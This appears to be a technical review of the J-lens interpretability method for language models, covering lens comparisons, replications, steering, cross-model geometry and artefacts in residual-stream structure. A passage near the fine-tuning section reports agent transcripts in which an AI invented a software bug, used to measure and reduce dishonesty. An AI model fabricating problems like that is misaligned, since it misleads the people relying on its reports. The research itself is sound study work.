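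The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weaker prediction as an advantage, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide the steps that lead to it. A tuned-lens readout also contains less information about the particular text than its accuracy suggests. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and without its constant vector, its readout is almost the same as the logit lens's. Its lead over the logit lens at these depths therefore comes from the constant, which is the same for every input.

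The three lenses agree almost completely near the output. In the middle layers, the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7 over roughly 20% of the depth, but the top tokens there often differ. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful, since it shows much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers and requires no fitting.

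### Which parts of the method matter

Gurnee and colleagues tested several variants of the lens on Sonnet 4.5 and got fairly consistent results. By default, they compute derivatives up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readout. Freezing the attention weights sometimes increased the vectors' effects on the output. Taking the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean, leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, and changing the kind of text made little or no difference.

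It is less clear whether the lens needs to include future tokens. One variant uses only the effect on the current position (t′ = t), and another uses only later positions (t′ > t). Nanda interprets the results differently from the paper's summary. He thinks variants restricted to the current position barely beat the logit lens on these tests, so the gain comes from including future tokens. In his example, a model processing the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" along with other facts, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens based only on the next word would therefore probably miss it.

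If every pair of positions counts equally, the average also consists mostly of effects on later tokens. A passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs with t′ ≥ t, and only 128 of them (1.6%) have t′ = t. The effect on the same position is probably larger, though, because the residual stream carries it forward directly.

The tests may understate the value of the current-position variant. Gurnee and colleagues credited a lens for finding the concept at any layer, including late layers where the logit lens already works well. Nanda says they found the current-position J-lens more readable than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage this scoring largely misses.

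With only 10 passages, the J-lens already outperformed both alternatives, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. In the example with d = 5,000, using 10 passages instead of 1,000 reduces the number of backward passes from 5 million to 50,000. These results do not show that the average has converged for every token, since the tests cover a limited set of concepts.

### Replications on open models

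Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They stopped at the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens of each passage, whose vectors were unusually long. They had to write new test prompts, partly because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
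| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked much higher than others |
| Two-step facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymes | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

The association experiment was counted as a success because its data accepted only one correct word per prompt. In other experiments, swapping the item the model was about to name had a weak positive effect, and telling the model to keep a concept in mind while it did something else was moderately successful at making the concept appear in the lens.

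The result for two-step facts raises the most doubt about the lens. If a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping "France" for another country may work because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness", so the swap partly exchanges the answers too. Comparing swaps at different depths made this explanation unlikely for Claude, but in Qwen swapping the answers worked better at every depth. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could answer were too easy and often involved closely related pairs. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to errors by his group or to the model's limited abilities.

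He nevertheless concludes that the core claims replicated. The evidence supports that conclusion better for reading than for swapping. The results on translation, typing errors and probably associations show that the lens can reveal unspoken intermediates in another company's model. The failures could mean that the lens works less well for Qwen or that Qwen does less of this kind of reasoning.

Nanda says that a coding agent did most of the replication working from the paper, though he recommends checking its work. Computing a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four passages took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors, and the lens seemed to work reasonably well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models. Its developers found that swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models and worked better when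 applied to fewer layers.

### Predicting the effects of steering

A broader test covered 19 open models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow of University College London steered each model towards 300 words, one at a time. Halfway through the network, they added the word's J-lens vector at almost every position, scaled to the length of a typical residual-stream vector.

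In 18 of the models, the push made the chosen word the highest-scoring of 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52%, but applying the push deeper in the network raised this to 98.7%. These success rates are impressive, but the J-lens picks its vectors because they raise the score of their own token, so failure would have been a serious problem for the method.

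The side effects of steering on other words are a harder test of the first-order formula. If v_s is the vector for the steered word and v_t the vector for another word, the formula predicts that the other word's score will rise in proportion to the dot product v_s · v_t. Steering towards "dog" should therefore raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Across the 19 models, the predicted and measured shifts had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled. This agreement is informative because the push is so large that a first-order formula is not guaranteed to be accurate. However, a rank correlation tests only the order of the shifts, not their size.

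The two results show that a push along this vector has largely predictable effects on the models' words. Neither shows that the models represent "dog" along this vector or use it to reason about dogs.

### Do different models have the same geometry?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* also compares the J-lens vectors of different models. It uses "J-space" to mean the geometry of these vectors, not the set of their sparse non-negative sums. Its lens sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If all passages have the same length and every pair of positions has equal weight, this changes only the vectors' magnitude.

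Two models' vectors cannot be compared directly because each model has its own axes and width. Murphy and Brostow therefore measured how similar each word's vector was to every other word's within each model, then compared these patterns between models. Their index is 1 if the patterns are proportional and about 0 if they are unrelated. For 23 language models and 1,456 words, the index averaged 0.78 in late layers between models from different families.

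Much of that agreement exists before the layers do anything. The rows of the unembedding matrix alone gave an index of 0.64. In ten models, the researchers kept the trained unembedding but replaced all the layers' weights with random ones, and the index was still 0.57. The increase from 0.57 to 0.78 depends on trained layers. It does not seem to come only from simple word statistics, because the index was still 0.72 after they removed what word co-occurrence and GloVe embeddings could explain.

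If two models arrange words in the same way, a rotation should turn one model's vectors into the other's. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 new words between models. They then compared the side effects of each transferred vector with those of the receiving model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map, which could also stretch the axes. Between text models, rotated average activations reached a correlation of 0.81 with the effects of the receiving model's own activations, so this kind of transfer isn't specific to the J-lens.

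Rotations also worked between text and images. The researchers took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL's image encoder. The model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. Such swaps succeeded 87% of the time across four source models and 24 pairs of objects. Qwen3-VL was trained on images with text, but transfers also had some effect on image classifiers trained without text. That effect was only 23% as large as the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and two thirds of the increase also went to related classes.

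These results make it unlikely that the J-lens geometry is an accident of one model's training. But a shared geometry could reflect the relations between words that any good predictor must learn, so it is not evidence that models share a mechanism for reasoning.

### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have their own token. Many models split numbers into digits, for example, so no single J-lens vector stands for "twenty-two", even if the model has a direction for it. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to multi-token words and phrases, but the basic lens can at best show fragments of them.

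A model's vocabulary can change what researchers find with the J-lens. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the J-lens when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But removing them from the residual stream had little effect, and the group calls its findings preliminary. A model with an English vocabulary might have the same concept but no token that reveals it.

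The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and even in later layers the top tokens at some positions have no apparent connection to the text. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these readouts come from errors in the averaging, concepts without a token or content they failed to recognise. They also do not know whether the early layers lack content the model could put into words or have such content but the lens cannot read it.

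Noise in the J-lens vectors matters more for interventions than for reading. Suppose the model writes a concept along a unit vector w, and the concept's normalized J-lens vector v has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with w. The lens may still rank the right word first. But if the stream contains w with coefficient 1, removing its component along v leaves a reading of 0.36 along w. Reducing that reading to zero requires subtracting 1.25v, which also moves the stream by 0.75 in a direction unrelated to the concept. So a failed ablation is weak evidence that the concept is unimportant, and part of a successful ablation's effect may come from the error in v. Nanda therefore expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them, and he expects many false positives.

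The average also cancels effects whose sign depends on the context, as in the earlier a·b example. A feature that redirects later computation without making any particular word more likely will be missing from the readout or weak in it. The model may therefore still have a concept and use it when the word for it is absent from the readout. Because the J-lens measures influence only on words, a direction that ranks low may still have substantial influence on other parts of the computation.

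## Small directions with large effects, and why next-token training produces them

The J-space component of an activation is small but seems to have a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that it explains at most 10% of the variance of the residual stream, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Yet swapping two J-lens vectors often changes the model's answer. We define a direction's leverage as its effect on later computation relative to its share of the variance. This is a working definition, not an established measure.

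### Variance and effect

Suppose an activation is the sum of two uncorrelated components, one with 7% of the variance and the other with 93%. The later layers multiply the small component by 10 and the large one by 1. A gain of 10 multiplies variance by 100, so the two components contribute output variances of

0.07 × 10² = 7

0.93 × 1² = 0.93

The small component supplies 7 of the 7.93 units of output variance, or about 88%. Its leverage, which is its share of output variance divided by its 7% share of input variance, is 12.6, compared with 0.13 for the large component. Even with a gain of 3.6, the small component would supply half of the output variance.

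In this example, a method that ranks directions by variance would put the large component first. Keeping only that component would preserve 93% of the variance but lose 88% of what reaches the output. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem, because their training loss counts squared error in the activation whether or not that error affects later layers.

A direction can also have high variance and almost no effect. Suppose three tokens have the rows (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −1) in the unembedding matrix W_U. Moving the final stream by 50 along the first axis adds 50 to every logit, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. If activations vary by 50 along this axis and by 1 along the other, the first axis has 99.96% of the variance and no direct effect on the prediction. It can still affect the prediction indirectly, because the final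 normalisation divides by the vector's length, so a large first coordinate shrinks the second and makes the prediction less certain.

As with the ranking of singular vectors, a component's contribution depends on the typical size of its changes as well as its gain. An experiment that pushes equally far along each component measures only the gain. In the example with gains of 10 and 1, equal pushes have effects that differ by a factor of 10, but for changes of typical size the factor is only 2.7.

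### Splitting a concept vector

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space component by splitting the vectors that represent whole concepts. To get a concept's vector, they recorded the residual stream just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with a non-negative sum of 16 J-lens vectors. They called this sum the J-space component and the remainder the non-J-space component. The J-space component held a median of 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which here means its squared length rather than variance across texts.

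In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the item the model had chosen for one it was unlikely to name. They scaled all the swaps to the same magnitude and counted how often the replacement reached the model's top five outputs.

| Vectors used in the swap | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
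| J-space components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

Success rates of 59% and 5% don't mean that one component has twelve times the effect of the other, because a swap that lifts the replacement only to sixth place counts as a failure. A modest difference in gain can therefore produce a large difference in success. Scaling the two components to equal magnitude also favours the J-space component. If a concept vector has length 1, its J-space component is about 0.25 long and its remainder about 0.97, so the scaling magnifies the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder.

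A second experiment makes the scaling an unlikely explanation. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. They added a vector to the residual stream throughout the user's message, at a range of strengths. At its best strength, the J-space component led the model to report the concept nearly as often as the pure J-lens vector did. The remainder produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger.

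The remainder could still have acted indirectly, if later layers detected the concept in it and wrote the concept into the J-space. To check, the researchers repeated both experiments while clamping the concept's J-lens coordinates, resetting them at every layer and position to their values without the intervention. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the other.

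This clamp may be weaker evidence than it seems. In the last few layers, a token's J-lens vector is nearly the same as its row in W_U, so holding that coordinate fixed also holds the token's logit nearly fixed. If the clamp includes those layers, it prevents the model from outputting "rugby" regardless of the route the information took.

A version with unspoken intermediate facts largely avoids this difficulty. For an intermediate such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all intermediates. A sum of 25 J-lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the resulting vector's variance. They swapped one intermediate for another on 90 prompts and counted how often the answer changed to match the new intermediate. Swapping the J-space components worked on 61% of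 trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors of the two words (60%). Swapping the remainders worked on 28% of trials, and this rate fell to 6% when they clamped the intermediate's J-space coordinates.

Here the clamp acts on the intermediate rather than the answer, so the fall from 28% to 6% is better evidence that the remainder works mainly through the J-space. The 25 tokens could include some close to the answer, which would make this evidence somewhat weaker. But the advantage of the J-space component is much smaller, roughly two to one instead of twelve to one. Much of the contrast in the first experiment therefore seems to come from asking the model to say the concept's own name, which is the effect that J-lens vectors measure.

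Neither experiment shows that the remainder is unimportant for other purposes. It may hold grammatical information, associated facts, or concepts that have no single-token name. A test that scores only one word would miss their effects.

### How the next MLP block responds

Swaps measure the final output, so to find out what happens inside the network, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP block. They define a direction's gain as the length of the block's output for a unit vector in that direction, divided by the median output length for random directions. A typical random direction therefore has a gain of 1.

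The gain of J-lens vectors is near 1 in roughly the first third of the network, rises to about 10 in the middle layers, and falls again near the output. By comparison, the directions along which the previous layer's neurons write have a gain near 1 throughout the network, so the MLP blocks do not simply amplify whatever earlier neurons write.

They repeated the measurement on the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), sorted by how strongly each one concentrates on a few J-lens tokens. The most concentrated 1% had the highest gain, and the bottom half stayed near 1. In the early middle layers, the top 1% had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that some SAE directions are closer to the model's own directions than J-lens vectors are, since each J-lens vector has to correspond to a token.

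Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that a block never receives one direction on its own. For example, a neuron might output ReLU(x − y), where x is its reading of "music" and y is its reading of "tax". It outputs 1 when "music" is present alone at strength 1, but 0 when "tax" is also present at strength 1. Testing "music" alone would therefore overstate its gain in texts about taxes on concert tickets.

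The figure of 10 also depends on how the block combines its readings. Many open models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two readings. When the readings are small, the block's output grows roughly with their square, so readings only 3.2 times larger give an output 10 times longer. The gain is still high, but it does not mean that neurons read J-lens vectors ten times as strongly.

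Comparing the weights avoids both issues. For each neuron, the researchers found the closest match to its input weights among the J-lens vectors and an equal number of directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle layers, compared with 50% by chance. By this measure, the preference for J-lens vectors in the middle layers is clear but fairly mild.

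### How much leverage the lens selects for

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a more basic objection in the external commentary on the paper. The J-lens identifies directions by their effect on the output, so we should expect it to find directions with large effects inside the network. These directions could produce their effects in different ways and might have little else in common.

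The mathematics of the Jacobian supports them. The J-lens vector of a token is J_ℓᵀ w, where w is the token's row in W_U. Multiplying by the transpose favours input directions with large singular values, and it would do so even if w were random. For a matrix with singular values σ_i, the squared gain along such a pulled-back direction is typically about

Σσ_i⁴ / Σσ_i²

while for a random input direction it is Σσ_i² / d. The first is never smaller than the second, and they are equal only if all the singular values are equal.

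The difference in gain depends on how unequal the singular values are. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, pulled-back directions have about 1.4 times the gain of random ones. In the earlier example of a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 4,095 of 1, the ratio is about 45. J-lens vectors will therefore have much higher gain than random directions in any network whose later layers respond mainly to a few directions, whether or not those directions are related to words. The fall in effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts measured suggests that trained networks tend to be like this.

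A suitable control would pull random output directions back through the same J_ℓ and measure their gain. None of the comparison directions in the MLP experiment came from this procedure. If the control directions also had a gain near 10, the result would be evidence about the shape of the Jacobian, not about vocabulary.

However, some of the evidence is hard to attribute to selection. J-lens vectors are constructed in the same way at every layer, and in the early layers they are concentrated in a small part of the residual stream, yet their gain there is close to 1. A large effect on the output therefore does not guarantee a strong response from the next block. The selection objection also applies less to the ranking of SAE directions, because that ranking depends on how unevenly a direction's scores are spread over tokens and would not change if all the scores doubled.

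The swaps of intermediate facts are even stronger evidence. The lens selects the vector for "China" because it makes the model more likely to say "China", but that does not guarantee that the vector will change the answer to a question about a capital city. Butlin and his co-authors accept that the central result was neither obvious nor predictable. They object mainly to inferring a single mechanism from many influential directions.

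### What the loss pushes an activation towards

Part of the explanation for these large effects may lie in the training loss. For one text, the loss is the sum over positions of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p_t′ is the list of predicted probabilities at position t′, and y_t′ is a list with 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others, then the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at t′ is p_t′ − y_t′. We leave out the final normalisation. The chain rule then gives the change to h_(ℓ,t) that reduces the loss fastest:

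push = Σ J_(t′,t)ᵀ W_Uᵀ (y_t′ − p_t′), summed over all positions t′ ≥ t

Here J_(t′,t) is the Jacobian of the last-layer stream at t′ with respect to h_(ℓ,t). From right to left, the bracket is the prediction error, W_Uᵀ maps it to a direction in the last-layer stream, and the transposed Jacobian maps that direction back to layer ℓ.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "Canada" and "the", reads the prompt "Ottawa is the capital of". The tokens' rows in W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the next token is "Canada", so the error is (0.7, −0.7). If the later layers turn a small change (a, b) into (b, 0.5a), the transposed Jacobian maps the error to (−0.35, 0.7). A small step in this direction raises the logit of "Canada" and lowers that of "the".

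We can also write the push in terms of tokens. Let v_k = J_(t′,t)ᵀ w_k be the direction at layer ℓ that raises the logit of token k most efficiently in this text. Each term of the sum is then

v_observed − Σ p_k v_k, summed over the vocabulary

so the push adds the direction of the token that came next and subtracts a weighted average of the directions of the tokens the model expected. In the example, this is 0.7 × (0, 1) − 0.7 × (0.5, 0), which is again (−0.35, 0.7). Averaging v_k over texts and positions gives the J-lens vector for token k. In each text, then, the loss pushes activations along single-text versions of the directions that the J-lens finds.

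Training changes activations only by adjusting weights, though. Suppose a neuron with activation a adds a times its output weights o to the stream. A step of gradient descent changes o in proportion to a times the push, so o accumulates the pushes from the texts in which the neuron is active. Suppose each push has a constant part of length 0.1 and a part of length 1 in a random direction. After 100 texts, the constant parts add up to 10 and the random parts to about 10. After 10,000 texts, the constant parts add up to 1,000 and the random parts to about 100.

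Next-token training favours directions whose effect is similar across texts, which an averaged Jacobian also ranks highly. If a direction helps in sincere texts and harms in ironic ones, the gradient updates to a neuron that writes it cancel, unless the neuron is active in only one kind of text. The same reasoning applies to the neurons that read the stream. If reading a direction tends to reduce the loss, their input weights grow along whatever the stream contains at those moments, so the neurons that write to the stream and those that read from it can adapt to each other.

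### Why circuits might share a direction

The sum over t′ includes every later position, so a fact can be worth representing even if it doesn't help predict the next word. This is Nanda's explanation of why a model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes "Michael Jordan". It isn't yet clear which facts will be useful, so the model looks up many at once for later positions to use. For instance, a news story about Jordan is more likely to mention basketball stadiums.

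Nanda expects the model to represent "basketball" along one consistent direction in each layer, because different circuits may use the concept and other players should also lead to it. He compares this to a well-defined interface in modular code. If only one circuit writes "basketball" and only one reads it, they don't have to use the shared direction. The argument therefore predicts that directions for widely used concepts have large effects for their size, but it makes no such prediction for specialised concepts.

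The circuits could share any direction, but training them all to use the same one is difficult because each text involves only a few of them, and the resulting updates may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction. Nanda's second argument, which he offers as a hypothesis, is that the output token provides a common reference. If the updates are at least slightly aligned with the token's output direction, the aligned components add up over training while the arbitrary ones cancel.

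In the formula for the push, the reference comes from the row w_k, which is the same in every text and at every position, while the Jacobian varies. For the current position (t′ = t), the residual connection contributes an identity matrix to the Jacobian, so the push towards token k always includes w_k itself. A change can affect later positions only through attention heads, whose matrices can rotate it, so the reference is weaker for facts that matter only later.

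The measured directions only partly fit this account. The comparison with the logit lens showed that a token's J-lens vector is almost unrelated to its row in W_U in the early layers. In the middle layers, the cosine between them is about 0.7, so about half of the vector's squared length lies along the row. Output directions could therefore be a good reference in the middle of the network, but the early layers need another explanation.

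Gurnee and colleagues suggest similar reasons why words are important. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so a format close to the vocabulary needs little translation before it affects the output. Most of the model's inputs are tokens too. They predict that a model that can generate images might develop a visual counterpart to this format. Testing this would be useful because Nanda's argument also supports the prediction.

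### Do models prepare for later tokens?

Both of these accounts assume that the residual stream contains information for use at later positions. The clearest example is the rhyming couplet discussed earlier, where swapping the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. Another is the injected thoughts experiment, where the vector for "lightning" was added during the user's message, but the model did not say "lightning" in its reply until it reported what it had noticed.

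These cases show that models can use such information, but not that training produced it for that purpose. A model might represent "basketball" at "Jordan" because this slightly improves its next-token prediction, with later positions benefiting by accident. The question is whether the terms with t′ > t in the formula shaped the representation or whether the term with t′ = t would have been enough. Nanda emphasises that including later positions improves the lens, but this does not answer the question, because the J-lens measures a representation's effect on later tokens whatever its origin.

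Fine-tuning provides a partial test. A chat model no longer has to predict what the user will write, and if the fine-tuning loss leaves out the user's tokens, it can shape the activations at those tokens only through their effect on the reply. Gurnee and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. Midway through that sentence, the base model's J-lens listed words such as "pain" and "feels", while the chat model's listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For a normal dose, the chat model's J-lens listed "safe".

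The same pattern appeared in three small sets of prompts, which covered ten hazardous situations, nine bereavements and seven requests to choose something without revealing it. In the last set, the chat model's eventual choice typically appeared in the lens while the model was still processing the request, whereas the base model's typically did not. The formula predicts this change when predictions of the user's words stop contributing. But fine-tuning also alters the training data, the objective and the model's tendencies, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

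Gurnee and colleagues ran a more direct experiment by deliberately changing the loss. They took ten thousand unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 carrying out tasks and appended a question asking the model to reflect, followed by a reflection based on ethical principles. They fine-tuned the model with a loss computed only on the reflection, so any gradient reaching the transcript's activations came from later tokens. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-lens before the model replied, and removing the J-lens vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22.

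The experiment shows that a loss on later text can change what the model represents in earlier text, and that this change affects behaviour. It doesn't show whether the change depends on gradients flowing back from the reflection to the transcript. The same weights process both, so learning to write the reflection could have changed how the model processes the transcript even without those gradients. Repeating the training with gradients blocked between the reflection and the transcript would distinguish these two explanations.

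### What the gradient does not determine

Even if the account of the pushes is right, it describes how training proceeds, not necessarily where it ends. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token in every context, the errors average to zero and so do the pushes. The model may end up using a different direction from the one in which the pushes first accumulated.

The training loss also does not determine a component's leverage. Suppose the model writes the small component of the first example 10 times as strongly, and the later layers read it with a gain of 1 instead of 10. Without normalisation, the outputs and the loss would be unchanged. The component would account for 88% of both the input and the output variance, so its leverage would fall from 12.6 to 1. The training loss alone therefore cannot explain why a component is small and its gain large.

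Other parts of training, such as weight decay, may break the tie. Consider a concept with one writing weight A and m reading weights B, where the product AB must equal 1 for every reader. The total penalty, A² + mB², is lowest when A is the fourth root of m and B is 1/A. With 16 readers, A is 2 and B is 0.5, so the readers' combined gain is √(16 × 0.5²) = 2, twice what it would be with only one reader. But the model also writes the concept twice as strongly, which makes its variance four times as large. Weight decay alone should therefore make widely read directions large.

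Rarity could explain why such directions have little variance overall, because a concept absent from 999 tokens in 1,000 adds little to the average even if the model writes it strongly when it is present. But rarity can't explain the figure of 6–7%, which describes vectors recorded while the model was about to discuss the concept. That figure is more likely low because the vector contains much more than the concept's name, such as the facts the model is about to use in its reply. Normalisation may also keep writes small, because anything that lengthens the stream shrinks every other signal in it. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these contributes.

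### What base models show, and what would decide

Chat training isn't the source of the J-space, since Gurnee and colleagues find readable J-lens content in a model trained only to predict text. They conclude that next-token prediction is sufficient to produce the structure. They do not know when in pretraining it appears, whether it appears gradually or suddenly, or how it depends on model size. Their base-model comparisons also consist mainly of readouts, which are weaker evidence of large effects than swaps would be. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of the human brain inspired the work, go further and say that the structure emerges because it is useful for flexible planning. Its presence in a finished base model is consistent with that explanation and with several others.

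Saved checkpoints from pretraining could help narrow down these explanations. Researchers could compute a new J-lens at each checkpoint, including the untrained network, and measure its vectors' variance share, MLP gain and success in swaps. They could take the same measurements for pulled-back random directions as a control. If the MLP gain rose just as fast for the control directions as for the J-lens vectors, training would be making the network more sensitive in general. If the gain for the J-lens vectors began to exceed the gain for the controls once Jacobians from different texts became more similar, that would support the argument from accumulating pushes.

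Training small models with altered objectives would test the causes more directly:

- **Blocking gradients between positions.** Each position would then get pushes only from its own next-token prediction. If facts such as "basketball" still appeared at "Jordan" and influenced later words, preparation for later tokens would not be needed to explain them.
- **Fixing the unembedding matrix at random values.** The rows for "basketball" and "NBA" would then be unrelated. If the output tokens anchor the shared directions, the middle layers should represent the two concepts along directions close to these arbitrary rows.
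- **Leaving one word out of the loss.** The model would read "basketball" as usual but get no training signal at positions where it comes next, and the loss would omit its logit elsewhere. If the concept still had a direction with a large effect on related words, its leverage could not depend on the model learning to say it.

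## When structure in a residual stream is more than an artefact

Most of the evidence so far concerns single directions. Researchers also report global structure, meaning patterns across many features, positions or layers, such as clusters of related words, circles of months, curves of numbers, hierarchies of categories and blocks of similar layers. Many of these patterns would arise even if the model made no use of them, although they can look too orderly to be accidental.

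### Four claims about a pattern

A report of global structure can make any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The pattern is in the measurements. For example, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in some plane.
2. The pattern exceeds a suitable null model, a comparison case that lacks the claimed structure but shares the other statistics.
3. The pattern recurs across random seeds, methods and models.
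4. The model uses the pattern, so changing it changes later computation in the way the pattern predicts.

Whether structure in a residual stream counts as more than an artefact depends heavily on the choice of null model. A circle of months would be very surprising in random vectors, but not in vectors built from word counts. Finding the same pattern in several models is weak evidence without a good null model, because a pattern that comes from the statistics of text will recur in every model trained on text. Evidence that a model uses the structure can also be ambiguous. If erasing a plane spoils the model's answers, the answers depend on something in that plane, but a different arrangement of the points might work just as well.

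### Patterns that need no mechanism

In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, as calculated earlier. A cosine similarity of 0.01 between the directions for "plural" and "past tense" could therefore arise without training having separated them.

Random updates can also produce smooth curves. Suppose each layer added an independent random vector of the same length to the residual stream. With many layers and dimensions, a principal component analysis (PCA) of the stream's path would give a first coordinate that follows cos(πt) and a second that follows cos(2πt), where t runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, a plot of one against the other is a parabola. The two components hold about 61% and 15% of the variance, so the plot would look like a good summary of an orderly process.

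The same random updates make neighbouring layers similar. The sum of the first m updates and the sum of the first n, with m smaller than n, have a cosine similarity of about √(m/n). This is 0.91 for layers 20 and 24 and 0.5 for layers 5 and 20. A claim that some layers form a block therefore needs evidence of a sharper boundary than this gradual decline would produce.

A few very large coordinates can dominate similarity scores. Suppose every activation has the value 100 in one coordinate and independent values of typical size 1 in the other 4,095. The cosine similarity of any two activations is then about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, even if the texts have nothing in common. Subtracting the average activation solves the problem in this example, but it would not if the large coordinate varied from text to text.

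Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between layers, has this weakness. It compares two layers by how well their patterns of similarity between texts agree. If X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per text and the averages subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |·| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the layers share one coordinate with variance 1,000, and each has 1,000 other coordinates with variance 1 that are independent of everything else. With enough texts, CKA is 1,000² / (1,000² + 1,000), or 0.999. The shared coordinate has only half of each layer's variance, but CKA squares the variances, so the other half barely counts. Without that coordinate, CKA would be close to 0.

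A large coordinate that distorts similarity scores may still have a function. Sun and colleagues examined dense latents in Gemma 2 2B that lie mostly in the ten directions to which the unembedding matrix responds least. Earlier work had found that such directions account for much of the residual stream's length but have little direct effect on the prediction. But ablating one of these latents changed the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) far more than ablating randomly chosen latents did. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling in the normalisation step, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

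### A circle from neighbouring months

Word statistics alone can produce geometric structure. Suppose, for example, that each month has a vector of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5 with the vectors for the months just before and after it and 0 with all the others, counting December and January as neighbours. Each row of the table of dot products is the row above shifted by one place, so the table's principal components are sine and cosine waves. After the average is subtracted, the first two components place the months on a circle in calendar order, with month m at an angle of 30m degrees, even though the vectors contain only information about neighbours. These two components explain 37% of the variance.

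The next two components go around the circle twice and hold another 30%. If we keep the average and these four components, the months have five dimensions, and their cosine similarities become:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

January and July now have a similarity of 0.15 that the original vectors lack. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) calls these rises and falls "ringing" and shows that they appear whenever the best low-dimensional approximation replaces vectors that resemble only their neighbours. A striped similarity table is therefore not evidence that January and July are related.

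Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in real text depends only on the time between them. They prove that this symmetry determines the geometry of simple word embeddings, and their predictions also match large language models. The geometry largely survives even if they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics, which for months could be the season, since "January" and "February" both occur near "snow" even when they never occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a sphere for stars and other celestial objects, a shape researchers had already found in language models.

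These results explain why the circles exist, and a model may still use them. But a null model for a circle of months has to include word statistics, which random vectors lack.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

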